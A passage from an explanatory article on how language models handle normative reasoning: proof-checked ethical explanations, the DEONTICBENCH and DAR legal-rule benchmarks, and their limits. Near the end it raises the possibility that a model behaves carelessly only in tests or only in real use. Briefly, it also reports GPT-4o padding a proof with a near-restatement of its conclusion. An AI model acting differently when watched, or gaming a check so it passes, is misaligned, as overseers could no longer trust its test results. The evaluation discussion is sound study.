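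2. The system checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other.
3. A prover tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the language model sees where the proof broke down and revises the explanation. The system allows up to three revisions.

In one example, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. We should respect people's autonomy, and promoting their well-being is good. According to the explanation, the refusal isn't an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains, and the patient ought to get the treatment.

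Farjami and colleagues tried four logics on 103 cases, 47 of them about bioethics, with GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model as translators.

| Logic | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | nothing about "ought", so norms need extra axioms | few explanations proved overall, but the best results on common-sense reasoning |
| KD, another name for SDL | the law against conflicts | the highest success rate, 78% with GPT-4o, and the fewest revisions |
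| Åqvist's system E | a ranking of worlds | more badly formed formulas |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | separate ideal and actual "oughts" | more badly formed formulas, but the fastest proofs |

SDL did best despite its paradoxes. The success rate measures only how often the system proved the conclusion it was given, not how often it would also prove a wrong one, so a logic that allows more inferences has an advantage. SDL's formulas are also simpler, which makes them easier for a language model to write correctly.

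The revisions can also add a premise that nearly states the conclusion. For the patient with the fever, GPT-4o completed the proof attempt in SDL by adding that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts. The prover can guarantee that the conclusion follows from this premise, but someone still has to decide whether the premise is true and whether the formulas mean the same as the English sentences.

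### Applying rules to cases

The second ability matters most in law and administration. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks based on US tax law, airline baggage policies, state housing law and immigration appeals. In each task, the model is given the rules and the facts of a case and must work out, for example, how much tax someone owes. The tasks are difficult because the model has to find the relevant rules among many irrelevant ones, notice exceptions and get the sums right. They rarely require reasoning from one "ought" to another.

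In April 2026, they reported results for eight models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which then computed the answer. The table gives the best score by any model on the hardest cases. For the two kinds of calculation, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For the other three, it is out of 100 and gives equal weight to both possible answers, and random guessing would earn about 50.

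| Task | Best direct answers | Best answers by program |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax | 41 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 44 (o3) |
| Calculating baggage fees | 38 (o3) | 91 (o3) |
| Judging claims about tax | 70 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 53 (Kimi K2) |
| Predicting immigration appeals | 72 (GPT-5.1) | 66 (GPT-5.1) |
| Answering housing questions | 32 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 47 (GPT-5.1) |

On baggage fees, o3's programs were right 91% of the time when the prompt included worked examples of such programs, but 19% of the time without them, which is worse than its direct answers. The models that answered directly had no worked examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the large apparent benefit came from programming and how much from the examples.

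Many of the wrong programs ran without an error message. The computer drew the correct conclusions from an incorrect translation of the law, and nothing in the output revealed the mistake. The hard sets are small. The one for calculating tax has only 35 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for o3's 44% on it runs from about 29% to 60%.

In the follow-up *DAR* (June 2026), Dou, Jurayj and colleagues put each set of rules in a file that the model could search, and let it run commands and small programs before answering. The table compares direct answers with the results from one such set of tools, Terminus-KIRA.

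| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, with tools | Baggage, direct | Baggage, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% | 3% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% | 19% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% | 14% | 1% |

The researchers conclude that the tools help the leading commercial models and harm open-source ones. Their tax results don't fit that conclusion, because Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored best. Size seems to matter more on tax, since the two smaller Qwen models did worse with the tools. On baggage fees, though, all three Qwen models did worse with the tools. This is partly because the open models ran out of time in a quarter of their attempts with the tools, and every such attempt counted as wrong.

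The tools also let the models do arithmetic by computer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the rules better. The scores from April and June are not comparable. For example, when answering directly, GPT-5.1 got 16% of the hard tax cases right in the first paper and 54% in the second. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning switched off in the June tests, so their scores probably understate what they could do. Companies have released stronger models since.

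### Doing what the norms require

None of these tests shows whether a model does what it ought to do. Their questions are about the duties of students, patients and taxpayers, and a model can answer them all correctly and still break its own rules. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people now use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that only practical use can show how closely they follow it.

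To measure this ability, researchers have to give a model a task in which breaking a rule would help, and observe what it does. The test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a root-level rule in the Model Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. But a model that didn't follow this rule might be careless only in tests or only in real use, and we couldn't tell which from its answers to questions about the rule.
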